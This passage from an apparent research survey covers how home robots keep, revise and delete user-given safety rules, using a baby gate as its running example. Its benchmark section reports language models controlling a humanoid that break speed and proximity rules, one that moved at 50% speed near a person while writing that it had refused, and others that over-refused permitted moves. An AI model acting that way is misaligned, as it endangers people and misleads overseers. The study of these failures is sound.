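| What is on the table | What the user says | What should change |
|---|---|---|
| A bowl | "Go near the bowl" (a mistake) | Add the bowl |
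| A bowl and a laptop | "Don't spill on my laptop" | Add the laptop |
| A bowl overlapping the laptop | "Wait, ignore the bowl now" | Remove the bowl |
| A phone overlapping the laptop | "Good, don't spill on my laptop" | Nothing, apparently |
| A phone | "Don't spill on my phone too" | Widen the laptop feature to all electronics |

FLEX matched the user's preferences after one or two corrections and kept performing well as it received more. The other methods needed more corrections, and their performance fell as they collected irrelevant features.

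The fourth row shows how a wrong rule can produce the right behaviour. The arm keeps clear of the phone only because the laptop is in the same place, so the user sees nothing to correct until someone takes the laptop away. Similarly, a robot vacuum avoiding a toy box in front of the baby gate seems to obey the gate rule until someone moves the box.

Twelve people from a university then tried FLEX and two of the other methods. They watched the arm's current movement and the desired one in simulation, and typed a correction at each of five stages. They rated FLEX higher than the method that only adds features on three measures: task performance (p = 0.035), understanding what they wanted (p = 0.006) and not changing things it should have left alone (p = 0.047). Compared with the method that starts from every feature, FLEX was rated significantly higher only for understanding what they wanted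 (p = 0.031). Ease-of-use ratings didn't differ significantly.

The researchers later combined these people's corrections with expert demonstrations on a real arm, and FLEX again learned the right preferences by the end of the sequence. But the participants always had the correct movement in front of them for comparison, which a parent doesn't have, so we can't tell from the study how often people would notice that a rule needs editing.

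### Why FLEX's edits aren't safety rules

FLEX edits preferences, which the robot can trade off against each other, so the arm may still pass close to the laptop if that shortens the route enough. A safety filter enforces its constraints regardless of how much shorter the route would be without them.

Extending a rule to more objects can weaken its protection of each one. The example code that FLEX gives its language model averages a feature over all matching objects. If a feature that covered one laptop is extended to four devices, coming too close to one of them counts a quarter as much as before, unless new demonstrations change the feature's weight. Adding objects to a rule in a filter, by contrast, does not change the protection of each one.

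FLEX also does not account for how strongly the user feels about a feature. "Stay even further away from the laptop" concerns a feature that is already on the list, so FLEX adds no feature and still learns the weights from the demonstrations. A form with a buffer field suits this edit better, because the software can change 1.0 metres to 1.5 and show the parent the new number.

GENERALIZE depends on common sense, and *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* acknowledges that this fails for personal or counterintuitive preferences. A language model can infer that someone who protects a laptop also wants to protect a phone. But if a parent wants the robot to stay off one floorboard because its creaking wakes the child, the model is unlikely to infer that reason and might extend the rule to the whole wooden floor.

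A designer could still use the three operations to edit a filter's list of rules. Because ADD and GENERALIZE make the robot more cautious, they could take effect immediately, as long as the parent can see and undo them.

### Why a filter has trouble forgetting

To delete a rule, the software needs a record of which part of the failure set came from that rule. Santos and colleagues' system doesn't keep this record. It merges every forbidden patch of floor into a single map, where the forbidden area can only grow.

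Trying to revoke a rule could even make that system apply it again. The system joins everything the person has said so far and passes the text to the object detector. If the parent says "avoid the baby gate" and later "you can go near the baby gate now", the text mentions the gate twice. The detector is designed to find the objects a phrase describes, not to process permission, so it would probably mark the gate again.

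Users of the laser-pointer system that Sprute and colleagues built in 2017 could not remove the borders they had drawn. The software marked a forbidden area as occupied, just as it would mark a wall. The researchers listed border removal as future work.

Remembering the gate's patch and subtracting it from the map isn't enough either. Suppose that the parent has also put the rug off limits, and the rug runs up to the gate. Then

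$$(\mathcal{F}_{\text{gate}} \cup \mathcal{F}_{\text{rug}}) \setminus \mathcal{F}_{\text{gate}} \neq \mathcal{F}_{\text{rug}}$$

because the subtraction also frees the strip of rug beside the gate. The software has to keep a separate set for each rule and rebuild the total from the ones still active:

$$\mathcal{F} = \mathcal{F}_{\text{base}} \cup \bigcup_{i\,\in\,\text{active}} \mathcal{F}_i$$

The base set $\mathcal{F}_{\text{base}}$ contains ordinary obstacles, including the gate itself, so deleting the rule lets the robot vacuum beside the gate but not drive into it.

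Feng and colleagues' system is already close to this design because it stores one form and one 3D model per rule. Deleting the form for the gate removes that rule from the calculation, and the filter can use the remaining rules at its next decision.

But the system also limits the number of forms, and the paper doesn't specify what happens when the list is full. If the software drops the oldest form to make room, a parent who adds an eleventh rule about a plant pot to a list of ten would unknowingly delete the gate rule from the first day and make the robot less safe. The software should instead keep all the existing rules and have the robot ask the parent which one to remove. Until the parent answers, the robot can stay out of the room with the plant pot.

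### Recomputing the filter after a deletion

Filters based on reachability have a further difficulty, because their value function, which stores the robot's safety margin for each position, has to change with the rules. Santos and colleagues compute the new function from the previous one, a method known as a warm start. Herbert, Ghosh and colleagues (2019), in *Reachability-Based Safety Guarantees using Efficient Initializations*, worked out when this gives the right answer.

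Adding a rule can only lower the true safety margins. The old values are therefore too high or already right, and Herbert and colleagues proved that the computation brings them down to exactly the right level. Deleting a rule can only raise the true margins, so the old values may be too low. The computation doesn't always manage to raise them, because it can stall where the values are flat. In that case, the only guarantee is

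$$V_{\text{old}}(x) \le V_{\text{updated}}(x) \le V_{\text{true}}(x)$$

The updated filter never permits anything unsafe, but it may keep avoiding parts of the floor that the parent has reopened to the robot. To someone watching from the hallway, the robot would seem to have ignored the parent.

In practice, Herbert and colleagues nearly always got the exact answer after loosening a constraint too. The computation stalled completely only when they started from an unrealistic guess that treated every state as unsafe. The larger drawback is that a warm start can be slower. In a simple simulated example, it took 9.3 seconds after they shrank the forbidden region, compared with 6.0 seconds from scratch. After they enlarged the region, the warm start was slightly faster (6.0 seconds against 6.4). *Scalable Learning of Safety Guarantees for Autonomous Systems using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*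 (2021) relies on the same guarantee to update a filter when a robot revises its estimate of outside disturbances.

A filter should therefore use a warm start when someone adds a rule and start from scratch when someone deletes one. The extra time matters little after a deletion, because the robot keeps driving under the old, stricter filter until the new one is ready. The parent waits only a few seconds, so the robot can also check the request first.

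### When the correction itself is wrong

People can be wrong when they correct a robot. A parent who saw the baby gate folded against the wall in the morning may tell the robot "the baby gate is gone", not knowing that their partner put it back at lunchtime.

Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Yield*, point out that research on correcting robots usually assumes that the correction is right. They note that Thierauf and colleagues, who built a system for changing a robot's actions and goals through speech, listed invalid corrections as an unsolved problem. GAVA, the method in *Knowing When to Yield*, chooses whether to accept a claim, reject it, look for evidence or ask the speaker.

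Let $\pi$ be the probability that the claim is true, $C_{FA}$ the loss from accepting a false claim and $C_{TR}$ the loss from rejecting a true one. The expected losses from accepting and rejecting are

$$R_{\text{accept}} = (1-\pi)\,C_{FA}, \qquad R_{\text{reject}} = \pi\,C_{TR}$$

Suppose there is a 90% chance that the gate really is gone, and that asking and looking always reveal the truth. Wrongly dropping the rule carries a loss of 20, and wrongly keeping it a loss of 1. For asking and looking, the table uses the default losses from Cheng and colleagues.

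| Response to "the baby gate is gone" | Calculation | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Accept it and drop the rule | 0.1 × 20 | 2.0 |
| Refuse and keep the rule | 0.9 × 1 | 0.9 |
| Ask the parent | cost of a question | 0.25 |
| Go and look | cost of a look | 0.10 |

The robot should check, even though the parent is probably right. It should accept the claim without checking only if the probability that the parent is right is above 99.5%, where the expected loss from accepting falls below 0.10.

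Real answers are less reliable. GAVA allows for this with two more quantities, the probability $\gamma$ that the reply settles the matter and the probability $\eta$ that such a reply is correct:

$$R_{\text{ask}} = c_{\text{ask}} + (1-\gamma)\min(R_{\text{accept}}, R_{\text{reject}}) + \gamma(1-\eta)\big[\pi C_{TR} + (1-\pi)C_{FA}\big]$$

If the parent always gives a clear reply and 90% of replies are correct, asking has an expected loss of 0.25 + 0.1 × 2.9 = 0.54, which is still better than refusing.

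But the formula assumes that a reply is equally reliable whether the original claim was true or false. A parent who sincerely believes that the gate is gone will give the same answer again. If the robot then drops the rule, asking has only increased the expected loss, which is now 0.25 + 2.0 = 2.25. Asking again helps when the robot may have misheard, but if the parent may be mistaken, the robot should look for the gate or ask someone else.

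Looking can fail too. If a look settles the matter with probability $\rho$ and otherwise leaves the robot where it started, its expected loss is

$$R_{\text{look}} = c_{\text{look}} + (1-\rho)\min(R_{\text{accept}}, R_{\text{reject}}, R_{\text{ask}})$$

With a perfectly reliable answer as a fallback and $\rho$ = 0.8, this comes to 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.15. A camera that overlooks a gate is worse than one that can't decide. If the detector misses 5% of gates, looking adds an expected loss of 0.1 × 0.05 × 20 = 0.10, which doubles its total to 0.20.

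In GAVA's simulated homes, the robot may conclude that an object isn't in a cabinet only after it has opened the cabinet and received a complete list of the contents. By the same standard, a robot vacuum needs a clear view of the whole doorway before it can treat the gate as gone. A camera image in which the detector finds no gate isn't enough.

### What the tests of GAVA showed

Cheng and colleagues tested GAVA in a text-only simulation of household tasks. At 162 points in these tasks, the program received claims about where an object was, for example that a saltshaker was in a particular cabinet. Each true claim was paired with a false claim that the object was in another place the robot could reach.

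GAVA sorted all the claims correctly when it could inspect the places they mentioned, but so did a program that always looked. Programs that always accepted or always rejected claims were right half the time, as the design guaranteed. Accuracy is therefore less informative here than whether GAVA can save effort by looking only when it needs to.

The researchers gave GAVA statistics from other simulated homes about where objects usually are. Over 308 new test runs, they added up penalties for actions and questions, plus 6 for each wrong decision. GAVA's total was an average of 0.577 per run lower than that of the program that always looked. GAVA made four wrong decisions, while a program that used the same statistics but could only accept or reject made 32.

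GAVA did better by 0.208 per run than a program that could also ask but never look, with a 95% interval from 0.630 better to 0.224 worse. The tests therefore support checking doubtful claims, but they don't establish that looking is better than asking. They involved no people, cameras or physical robots, and the researchers chose the costs and the reliability of the simulated speakers. All the programs also finished every task, so no mistake had lasting consequences, as it could if a robot woke a child or fell down the stairs.

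GAVA also handles only claims about facts. The robot can check "the gate is gone" with its camera, but "forget about the gate" is a decision, and the camera can't show whether the parent was right to make it. Even a true claim may not be a reason to drop the rule. If the family has removed the gate but the child still sleeps in that room, the doorway is now open to the robot. It should accept that the gate is gone and ask whether to keep out of the bedroom.

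### Who may loosen a rule

If wrongly dropping a rule is 20 times as bad as wrongly keeping one, a robot that can't look or ask should drop a rule on someone's word only if it is more than 95% sure that the rule no longer applies. It should add a rule on much weaker evidence. The simplest way to do this is to let anyone tighten the rules but restrict who can loosen them.

In a home, it often matters who is speaking. One parent might put the bedroom off limits, and the other might send the robot in to fetch laundry. A four-year-old might invite it in to play, and a grandparent who finds it annoying might tell it that it can go anywhere.

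Feng and colleagues tell their system's language model to ask for clarification when two instructions conflict. However, the person who answers will usually be the one who just spoke, and they will naturally confirm what they said. Without a record of who made each rule, the latest speaker's instruction will in practice override the earlier one.

A safer starting point is to give each person $p$ their own failure set and enforce all of them together:

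$$\mathcal{F} = \mathcal{F}_{\text{base}} \cup \bigcup_{p} \mathcal{F}_p$$

Everyone can then withdraw their own rules, but no one can cancel another person's by accident. The household still needs a way to overrule someone, since otherwise a child could ban the robot from the kitchen forever. One possible arrangement is:

| Speaker | Tightening a rule | Loosening a rule |
|---|---|---|
| Parent | Takes effect at once | Takes effect after confirmation, and the robot notifies the other parent if it was their rule |
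| Child | Takes effect at once and ends that evening unless a parent keeps it | Goes to a parent as a request |
| Visitor | Takes effect at once and ends with the visit | Applies only to the visitor's own rules |
| Babysitter | Takes effect at once | Can suspend the rules that a parent has listed, until the parent returns |

The babysitter has a separate row because authority depends on who is responsible for the child at that moment. A parent should be able to give a babysitter authority for an evening without giving it to every guest.

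This arrangement depends on the robot identifying the speaker correctly. A robot that recognises people by voice could mistake an older child for a parent, or respond to a voice from the television. Accepting a new rule by mistake makes the robot too cautious for a while, but accepting a deletion by mistake may remove a rule that protects the child. The robot can therefore accept new rules from any voice and require that changes loosening a serious rule come from a parent's phone.

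Workplaces can control access more tightly. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), the international standard for industrial robots, has separate clauses on setting the parameters of safety functions and on limiting a robot's motion through software. It also lists functional safety among the topics for the robot's instruction handbook. But the standard is written for workplaces that exclude the public, where everyone near the robot is a working adult. It expressly excludes household products and service robots that the public can reach.

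A factory can make one trained person responsible for the safety settings and keep everyone else away from them. That doesn't work in a home, where the child can't be kept away from the robot and the person responsible for the settings may be asleep or out. But a home robot can still keep changes to its safety rules separate from ordinary commands. "Fetch the laundry" shouldn't count as permission to delete the gate rule, even though the robot can't obey both. The robot could instead offer to suspend the rule for one trip, show the parent what that would involve, and record the change.

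### The case for making loosening easy

If adding a rule is easy and removing one is hard, rules will pile up. Suppose that a family adds four rules a month and that three concern something temporary, such as wet paint or a sleeping guest. After a year, the family has added 48 rules, and 36 of them are out of date. If the family deletes a third of the outdated ones, 36 rules remain on the list, and 24 of them are out of date.

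Rules that seem harmless separately can also block the robot when combined. Suppose a hallway is two metres wide, with the gate on one side and a shoe rack 30 centimetres deep on the other. A robot with a radius of 25 centimetres can pass while staying one metre from the gate, but its centre must keep to a strip 20 centimetres wide. If someone then tells it to stay 25 centimetres away from the shoe rack, the strip disappears, and the robot can no longer reach the rooms at the far end.

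The case for caution also weakens over time. The loss of 1 for wrongly keeping the gate rule applies to a single occasion. If that loss recurs every day, refusing to drop the rule has an expected loss of 2.7 after three days, more than the 2.0 for accepting the parent's word at the start. Keeping the rule is a good way to gain time for checking, but a robot that never checks will eventually do worse than one that trusts the parent.

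A stricter rule is not always safer. A robot that must stay away from the stove can't turn off a burner someone left on. If a parent falls in the bedroom, the gate rule stops the robot from bringing them a phone. A family that finds the rules too much trouble to change may switch off the whole filter, including the protection at the stairs.

The losses are still unequal, but these objections are a reason not to treat every loosening alike. A rule should be harder to remove if it prevents more serious harm. Anyone in the family could remove the rule about the rug with one sentence, but removing the rule about the top of the stairs would require a parent to confirm on the phone.

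Designers can also reduce the number of rules that need deleting. When the parent adds a rule about wet paint, the robot can suggest an end time. For older rules, the list on the parent's phone could show how often each one has changed the robot's route and when the robot last saw the object. If the baby gate hasn't been in its doorway for two weeks, the robot can ask whether the rule should stay. It shouldn't delete the rule without asking, because the gate may just be out for repair.

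When a parent loosens a serious rule, the robot can make its first trip under the new rule while the parent watches. It might drive slowly past the bedroom door once, with its suction off, and offer a single button that restores the old rule. If the parent deleted the wrong rule or misjudged the distance, they can then see the mistake and reverse it before the child's next nap.

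## Carrying corrections over to later tasks

A parent who corrects the gate rule today expects the robot to follow the correction tomorrow. The robot can fail by forgetting the correction or by applying it more widely than the parent meant. Suppose the parent said, "Stay a metre away from the baby gate, she's asleep," while the robot was vacuuming. The robot could make either error once the task, room or month changes.

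| What changes | The robot forgets the correction | The robot applies it too widely |
|---|---|---|
| Task | It treats the rule as part of vacuuming and rattles past the gate with the laundry during a nap | It won't collect the laundry in the evening, when the child is awake |
| Room | The child and the gate move to the guest room for a week, and it vacuums outside that door | It also avoids the gate that keeps the dog out of the kitchen, and never cleans there |
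| Month | By April it has lost the rule, though the child still naps | By October the child has stopped napping, and it still leaves that end of the hallway dirty |

A robot can apply a correction to too many later tasks or too few, and reducing one error tends to increase the other. A robot that applies every correction everywhere remembers them all, but it avoids more and more of the house. If it treats each task as new, the parent has to keep repeating the same correction.

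### Loading every correction or looking up a few

The simplest way to keep a robot from forgetting corrections is to load all of them before every task. Chen, Jain and colleagues (2026) take this approach in *A Few Words Go a Long Way*. Their system, ARCHITECT, uses a language model to write programs for a robot arm. When a program fails, the user explains the mistake in words, such as "grasp the cup from the top". The model rewrites the program and saves the correction as a *skill*, a short written rule or piece of code. It reads all the saved skills before writing any later program.

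Six people used ARCHITECT to make the arm stand a cup upright on a table and then a box upright on a shelf. On the second task, the arm asked for help an average of 4.67 times per trial without the saved skills and 0.83 times with them. When nobody could correct the arm during the second task, it succeeded for four of the six people if it had the saved skills and for none if it didn't.

Both failures involved people who had given only one correction on the first task. If the arm happened to grasp the cup well, the person had nothing to correct, so there was no skill to save. A parent may likewise say nothing when the robot vacuums past the gate and the child happens to sleep through it.

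Long lists of corrections cause problems because language models become less reliable as their input grows. DROC, an early system (2023), therefore stored corrections as text and looked up only those from similar tasks. *From Local Corrections to Generalized Skills* (Christie, Dai and colleagues, March 2026) introduced MEMO, which also rewrites each correction in more general terms.

In MEMO, a language model first paraphrases the person's correction to remove details such as coordinates. It then files the result under the action the robot was performing and the objects involved. If the correction contains a broader lesson, the model adds a general entry that applies to any task. For example, "you hit the table while you were moving" could also produce an entry about keeping a safe height above the table.

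Before each new step, MEMO scores every stored entry $v$ against the planned step $q$:

$$r(q,v) = \frac{\lambda_1 \cos(q_{\text{act}}, v_{\text{act}}) + \lambda_2 \cos(q_{\text{obj}}, v_{\text{obj}})}{\lambda_1 + \lambda_2}$$

Here cos measures how close two phrases are in meaning, and the weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set how much the action and the object count. An entry about "grabbing" a handle scores well when the robot plans to "grasp" one.

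This works less well for a safety rule. The gate correction would be stored under "vacuum" and "baby gate". When the robot later plans to "fetch" the "laundry basket", neither key is a close match. If the similarities are 0.3 and 0.2, weighted equally, the score is only 0.25, and entries about baskets would rank higher. The keys describe what the robot is working on, but a hazard is often something it isn't supposed to touch. Safety rules should therefore be general entries, or the robot should look them up by what lies along its route.

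MEMO also merges related entries between sessions and discards those that contradict each other. Twenty people gave it 224 pieces of feedback on 20 simulated tasks. On five new tasks, it succeeded in 78% of attempts with merging and 42% without. The difference was large for pouring from a can (100% versus 40%), where the version without merging retrieved feedback unrelated to pouring. On a real arm, where people could still give corrections, the overall difference was small (88% versus 84%).

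These figures measure whether the arm finished its task, not whether it obeyed a prohibition. The merging step could weaken a prohibition, because it drops feedback that disagrees with programs that have worked. If the robot once vacuumed beside the gate while the family was out, and the software recorded that as a success, the merging step could drop the gate rule.

### Learning which rules apply

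Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Generalizable Approach to Safety-Aware Robotic Behavior Planning*, keep safety rules in a separate list and train a small network to select the ones that apply. Their system, published in November 2026, describes the camera image in words, combines this description with the task and calculates a score for each rule $i$:

$$d_i = \frac{x_i^\top w + b}{\lVert w \rVert}$$

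Here $x_i$ is a list of numbers that represents the rule, and the network computes $w$ and $b$ from the task and scene. The system applies the rule if $d_i$ is positive. It can therefore apply a rule about knives when someone is standing at the table but not when the room is empty, even though the rule's wording is equally close to the task in both cases.

The researchers trained the network on 50 scenes and tested it on 150 new combinations of task and scene, with 93 rules to choose from. The network found 37% of the rules that applied, and 40% of the rules it selected were correct. It selected exactly the right set in four of the 150 cases. Choosing the same number of rules by similarity of wording found 24% of the rules that applied, and 26% of those selected were correct.

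A second model inspects each plan before the robot moves and can reject it and add missing rules. After three rejections, the robot calls a person. In a separate test on 390 examples, the best inspector was right 97.7% of the time. An inspector can make up for many missed rules when the hazard is visible, such as scissors lying next to a roll of tape, but it can't reconstruct a rule that depends on one family's nap times.

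The system also adds rules to its own list once another model approves them. It worked through 50 scenes in five groups of ten. People judged three plans in the first group both safe and complete, then four, two, two and five in the later groups. These groups are too small to show whether the system was learning.

A robot in a home with 20 rules may not need to select which ones apply to each task. Selection matters when a language model has to read the rules, but a safety filter can check the robot's position against every active region at each step. The gate rule can then stay in the filter during vacuuming, laundry and every other task, and the robot only has to work out whether the rule's condition holds, in this case whether the child is asleep. Rules that can't be expressed as a region or a speed, such as keeping liquids away from electronics, may still need to be selected for each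 task.

### Choosing the scope when the robot stores the rule

The systems above mostly work out a correction's scope when a new task begins. The scope is easier to settle at the time of the correction, because the person is there to answer a question.

Liang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *MindMemOS*, describe a memory system for software agents that sorts each correction into one of three scopes before storing it. For the gate, they would look like this:

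| Scope | What the parent might say | What the robot should keep |
|---|---|---|
| This task only | "Leave that end for now, I'm on the phone" | Nothing once the run ends |
| This kind of situation | "Stay away from the gate when she's asleep" | The rule and its condition |
| Always | "Never push the gate open" | The rule without a condition |

MindMemOS doesn't save corrections of the first kind, but it can use them to delete an older memory that wrongly treated a one-off request as permanent. The evidence for this sorting step is one worked example about a person's social plans, in which the agent corrected a wrong answer.

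In *CarryOn* (October 2026), Wang, Liu and colleagues instruct a robot assistant's language model to save standing prohibitions and ignore one-off wishes such as "I don't want meat today". This is a sensible filter for food, but "Stay away from the gate, she's asleep" fits neither category. If the robot treats it as a one-off, the parent has to repeat it before tomorrow's nap, and if the robot treats it as permanent, it never cleans there. Many household safety rules probably fall between the two categories and need a condition, such as "while she's asleep".

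*TellOnce* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a system for coding agents, records more detail. It uses a language model to extract the requested behaviour, its scope, its conditions and any exceptions. The model then compares the new rule with the existing ones and can revise or replace them, but it removes a requirement only if the user explicitly takes it back.

TellOnce also tests its interpretation of a rule before checking for violations. It writes examples that obey the rule, break it or fall outside it, and a separate model call labels them without access to the intended labels. The check becomes active only if the two sets of labels match. For the gate, the examples could be a robot 1.5 metres away during a nap, a robot half a metre away during a nap, and a robot half a metre away after the child wakes. A home robot could show the same three examples to the parent.

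TellOnce's three scopes, its explicit conditions and its requirement for a clear retraction before deleting a rule should transfer well to robots, but two of its other defaults shouldn't. It leaves a rule inactive when the meaning is unclear, whereas a robot should enforce the stricter reading until someone clarifies. It also reminds the agent that the user's current instruction outranks stored rules, so on a home robot, "fetch the laundry" would cancel the gate rule. Both defaults make sense for preferences about how to write code, where a mistake usually wastes a few minutes.

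### When a preference changes

The tests of CarryOn compare remembering a preference with revising one. A person told a robot arm about their diet, the researchers restarted the program, and the person then said only "Make me a sandwich". The robot chose the right ingredients in all 24 subtasks. After the person told it in another conversation that their diet had changed, it chose correctly in 20 of 24.

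With four errors in 24, the difference could be due to chance, and the errors may not be independent, since several subtasks belong to one sandwich. Still, revising a preference is plausibly harder, because the robot has to store the new one and stop using the old one. A robot that gets one in six steps wrong after a parent changes the gate rule would need close supervision.

CarryOn also keeps a record of where things are. When it detects that an object isn't in its recorded location, the software rejects any further plan that doesn't update the record. In simulation, it both saved the new location and removed the old one in 153 of 176 cases (87%). If it saved only the gate's new location, the robot would avoid both the old doorway and the new one, and the parent might think that avoiding the old doorway was a separate fault.

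Some rules also depend on a second fact that can change. "Keep out of the room where the baby sleeps" covers the guest room only if the robot connects it with "she's in the guest room this week". One test of MindMemOS required it to answer from the latest of several contradictory facts. After archiving outdated memories, it correctly answered 92% of direct questions with the better of two language models, but only 25% of questions that combined several facts. The test removed the dates from the stored facts, which made the task harder than it needs to be in a home. A designer can avoid the problem by having the robot ask which room the parent means now and attach the rule to that room or gate.

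Personal profiles can also lead a robot to ignore safety rules. CarryOn keeps one profile per user and applies only the profile of the person making the request. With two profiles in memory, it chose correctly in 16 of 18 subtasks. Separate profiles work well for sandwich preferences, but if one parent sets the gate rule and the other asks the robot to clean the hallway, the robot could ignore the rule even when it chooses the right profile. The robot should therefore enforce everyone's safety rules, whoever is asking.

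### Remembering a rule and obeying it

A robot can have the right rule in memory and still break it. To measure this failure in coding agents, Zhou and colleagues took 29 preferences from one person's past corrections and tested six language models on 19 later tasks. They varied the information each model had about the corrections.

| What the agent had | Preferences it obeyed |
|---|---|
| No past corrections | 31.6% |
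| Corrections retrieved by a memory system, Mem0 | 42.5% |
| All the rules in writing | 55.0% |
| Only the relevant rules in writing | 54.0% |
| The relevant rules, with explicit conditions and a check on the result | 70.1% |

Giving the models only the relevant rules made almost no difference. Adding conditions and checks raised compliance by 16 percentage points, but the agents still broke three in ten preferences. In later tests with simulated users, agents with the full TellOnce system broke stored preferences less often than those with any alternative. Their violation rate was about 13% to 15% in travel planning, but 35% to 69% on another benchmark, depending on the model.

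Bajrami, Elshamouty and Kraus (2026), in *How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?*, looked for the same problem in language models that control a humanoid robot. Their benchmark, which they presented in September 2026, gives the model five rules at the start and never repeats them:

- Stop if the camera disconnects.
- Move at no more than 30% speed when a person is within one metre.
- Don't move at all when a person is within half a metre.
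- Sit down when the battery falls below 15%.
- Stay inside the marked workspace.

The model then receives 100 scripted commands, some of which push it to break a rule, such as "ignore the slow speed and just move there". In the main test, the sensor readings were made up and no robot moved. Each of four models went through the script five times with the full conversation in view, then five more times with only the latest 20 messages and a summary of everything earlier. The table shows the total violations over five sessions.

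| Model | Full conversation | Older messages summarised |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0 | 1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4 | 1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 19 | 36 |
| Qwen3 8B | 156 | 51 |

All four are small or older models, so newer ones may do better. With the full conversation, GPT-4o-mini broke the battery rule nine times, the speed limit six times and the camera rule four times. Claude broke two rules, the speed limit three times and the half-metre stop once. Qwen, which ran on a single graphics card, broke all five rules.

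The models also applied the speed limit too strictly. If someone nearby asks for a fast movement, the right response is to move at 30% speed. Given the full conversation, Gemini did this in an average of 1.8 of 17 cases per session and refused in the others. A larger Qwen model, tested only in simulation, committed no violations but flatly refused 62% of commands.

### What a summary can lose

A long-running assistant has to shorten its conversation history at some point, so rules could disappear in a summary. The benchmark's evidence on this is mixed. GPT-4o-mini's violations nearly doubled when the software summarised older messages, even though the rules themselves stayed in the model's context throughout. Summarising removed the early exchanges in which the model had checked every sensor before moving, and it then skipped these checks more often (28.8 times per session, up from 18.4).

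But the number of violations varied widely between identical sessions, from 0 to 13 with the full conversation and from 2 to 10 with the summary, so the increase could be due to chance. When the researchers repeated the test in a physics simulation, GPT-4o-mini committed slightly fewer violations with the summary (29) than with the full conversation (34). Qwen's violations fell by about two-thirds with the summary in both tests.

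The full conversation also made rules persist after they should have stopped applying. In four of its five sessions, GPT-4o-mini kept refusing to move for up to eight commands in a row after the camera had reconnected. This never happened with the summary, which no longer included the old message about the disconnected camera.

The benchmark doesn't cover the more worrying case for a home, in which someone states a rule mid-conversation and the summary has to preserve it. A summary might shorten "Stay a metre from the gate when she's asleep" to "be careful near the gate". The simplest protection is to copy each rule into a separate store as soon as the person says it, and never to rebuild a rule from a summary.

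### Keeping hard limits outside the language model

Bajrami and colleagues conclude that separate software should enforce every limit that a sensor can check. Even the best models broke a rule occasionally, and a finite test can't show that a model never will. The models are also too slow. Their median response times ranged from 1.3 to 5.9 seconds. The benchmark allowed half a second to react to a lost camera, and a certified emergency stop works within milliseconds.

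Language models can also get stuck. In an early run, Gemini called the stop command hundreds of times without finishing its answer, so the researchers capped the number of calls. They recommend a separate watchdog program for this. A model's account of its behaviour is also unreliable. With a person 0.6 metres away, GPT-4o-mini moved the robot at 50% speed but wrote that it had rejected the command.

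The researchers would have the language model handle rules that can't be checked with a single measurement, such as not handing someone a tool blade-first. For the gate rule, a safety filter can enforce the one-metre distance, but a language model may be needed to work out from the parent's remarks whether the child is asleep. As with any loosening, the robot should switch the rule off only on clear evidence, such as the parent saying that the child is up.

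### Memory files that people can read

A parent can correct a stored rule more easily if they can see it. *A Glimpse into Long-term Physical Coexistence with Intelligent Robots* (Astribot Team, 2026) describes PHILIA, an assistant from July 2026 that controls one or more household robots. It keeps preferences and standing instructions in Markdown files (plain text with simple headings) and writes a dated note about each day's interactions. People can open and edit these files.

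When PHILIA plans a task, it searches the files and reads only the passages that seem relevant. Stored text can influence the plan but never controls the motors directly, and the robot's own software still runs its real-time safety checks. CarryOn stores its memory in the same format, so a user could find and correct a line stating that there is a carrot under the pink lid.

For the gate, a parent could change "1.0 m" to "1.5 m" without working out how to phrase the correction for the robot. They could also discover that the robot had stored "avoid all gates". However, neither team tested whether people read, understand or correctly edit such files. The experiments with PHILIA measured how well it recognises which requests are meant for a robot.

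If a parent editing the text file types "10 m" instead of "1.0 m", half the house becomes off limits to the robot. An edit also has no effect on the robot's movement unless the software rebuilds the forbidden region from the new text. After every edit, the robot should therefore show the new region on the map and ask for confirmation if the region has shrunk. A language model that maintains the file can introduce errors too, so the robot should keep the old version, and the model should be able to propose changes to the safety rules but not make them on its own.

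### Minutes of testing, months of use

Most of these experiments were too short for a rule to go out of date naturally. People gave feedback to MEMO in 30-minute sessions that added up to about 12 hours. The tests of ARCHITECT covered two similar tasks, and those of FLEX covered five corrections in a row. CarryOn simulated the passage of time by restarting the program. The humanoid benchmark's 100 commands take less than ten minutes at the cloud models' median response speed. TellOnce's 29 preferences come from about two months of real work, but all of it was done by one person with a coding agent.

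Within six months, a child may drop a nap, a family may rearrange the furniture, and a software update may replace the object detector. The parent will also have forgotten some of their own rules. A study in real homes would need to count forgotten rules and over-applied rules separately, because a single satisfaction score might not show an increase in either. Until such a study exists, a designer should assume that every rule will go out of date and store enough information to detect when it has.

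### A record for one rule

The table shows a record with enough detail for the robot to apply the gate rule later and for a parent to check it.

| Field | Entry for the baby gate |
|---|---|
| Words used | "Stay a metre away from the baby gate, she's asleep" |
| Who said it | A parent, by voice, in the hallway |
| Object | The white gate in the bedroom doorway, with a photo |
| Region | Everything within one metre of the gate, wherever it stands |
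| Scope | All tasks and all users, this gate only, whenever the child is asleep or the robot can't tell |
| Date | 3 March |
| Expiry or review condition | No automatic expiry; review on 3 June, or sooner if the gate moves |
| Last confirmed | 3 March, on the phone, with the region shown on the map |

The original words help a parent spot a misreading and let a better language model interpret the rule again later. The photo helps the robot distinguish this gate from the one that keeps the dog out of the kitchen. The region is relative to the gate, so when the gate moves to the guest room, the region moves with it.

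An expiry date removes a rule automatically, while a review date only prompts a question about whether to keep it. A rule about wet paint can have an expiry date, because little harm follows if it ends a few hours early. A rule that protects a child should have a review date, so that it stays in force if nobody answers.

How often to review a rule depends on how quickly it is likely to go out of date. Let $c$ be the cost of a question, $\lambda$ the chance per month that the rule becomes outdated, and $m$ the monthly loss from an outdated rule. With a review every $T$ months, a rule that becomes outdated stays in force for half an interval on average, so the monthly loss is roughly

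$$\frac{c}{T} + \frac{\lambda m T}{2}$$

which is smallest when $T = \sqrt{2c/(\lambda m)}$. If a question costs 1, an outdated rule costs 3 a month and the chance of it becoming outdated is one in twelve each month, the best interval is 2.8 months. If the rule blocks the robot's main route and costs 30 a month, the interval falls to about four weeks. The formula assumes that the parent answers correctly, which a hurried parent may not do.

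Some events are a reason to ask before the review date, despite the cost of another interruption:

- The robot finds the gate in a different doorway, or has a clear view of the usual doorway and the gate isn't there.
- A new task requires the robot to enter the region while the rule is active.
- Someone gives an instruction that contradicts the rule.
- The robot often can't tell whether the child is asleep, so the rule is active nearly all the time.
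- A software update changes the region that the robot draws from the same record.

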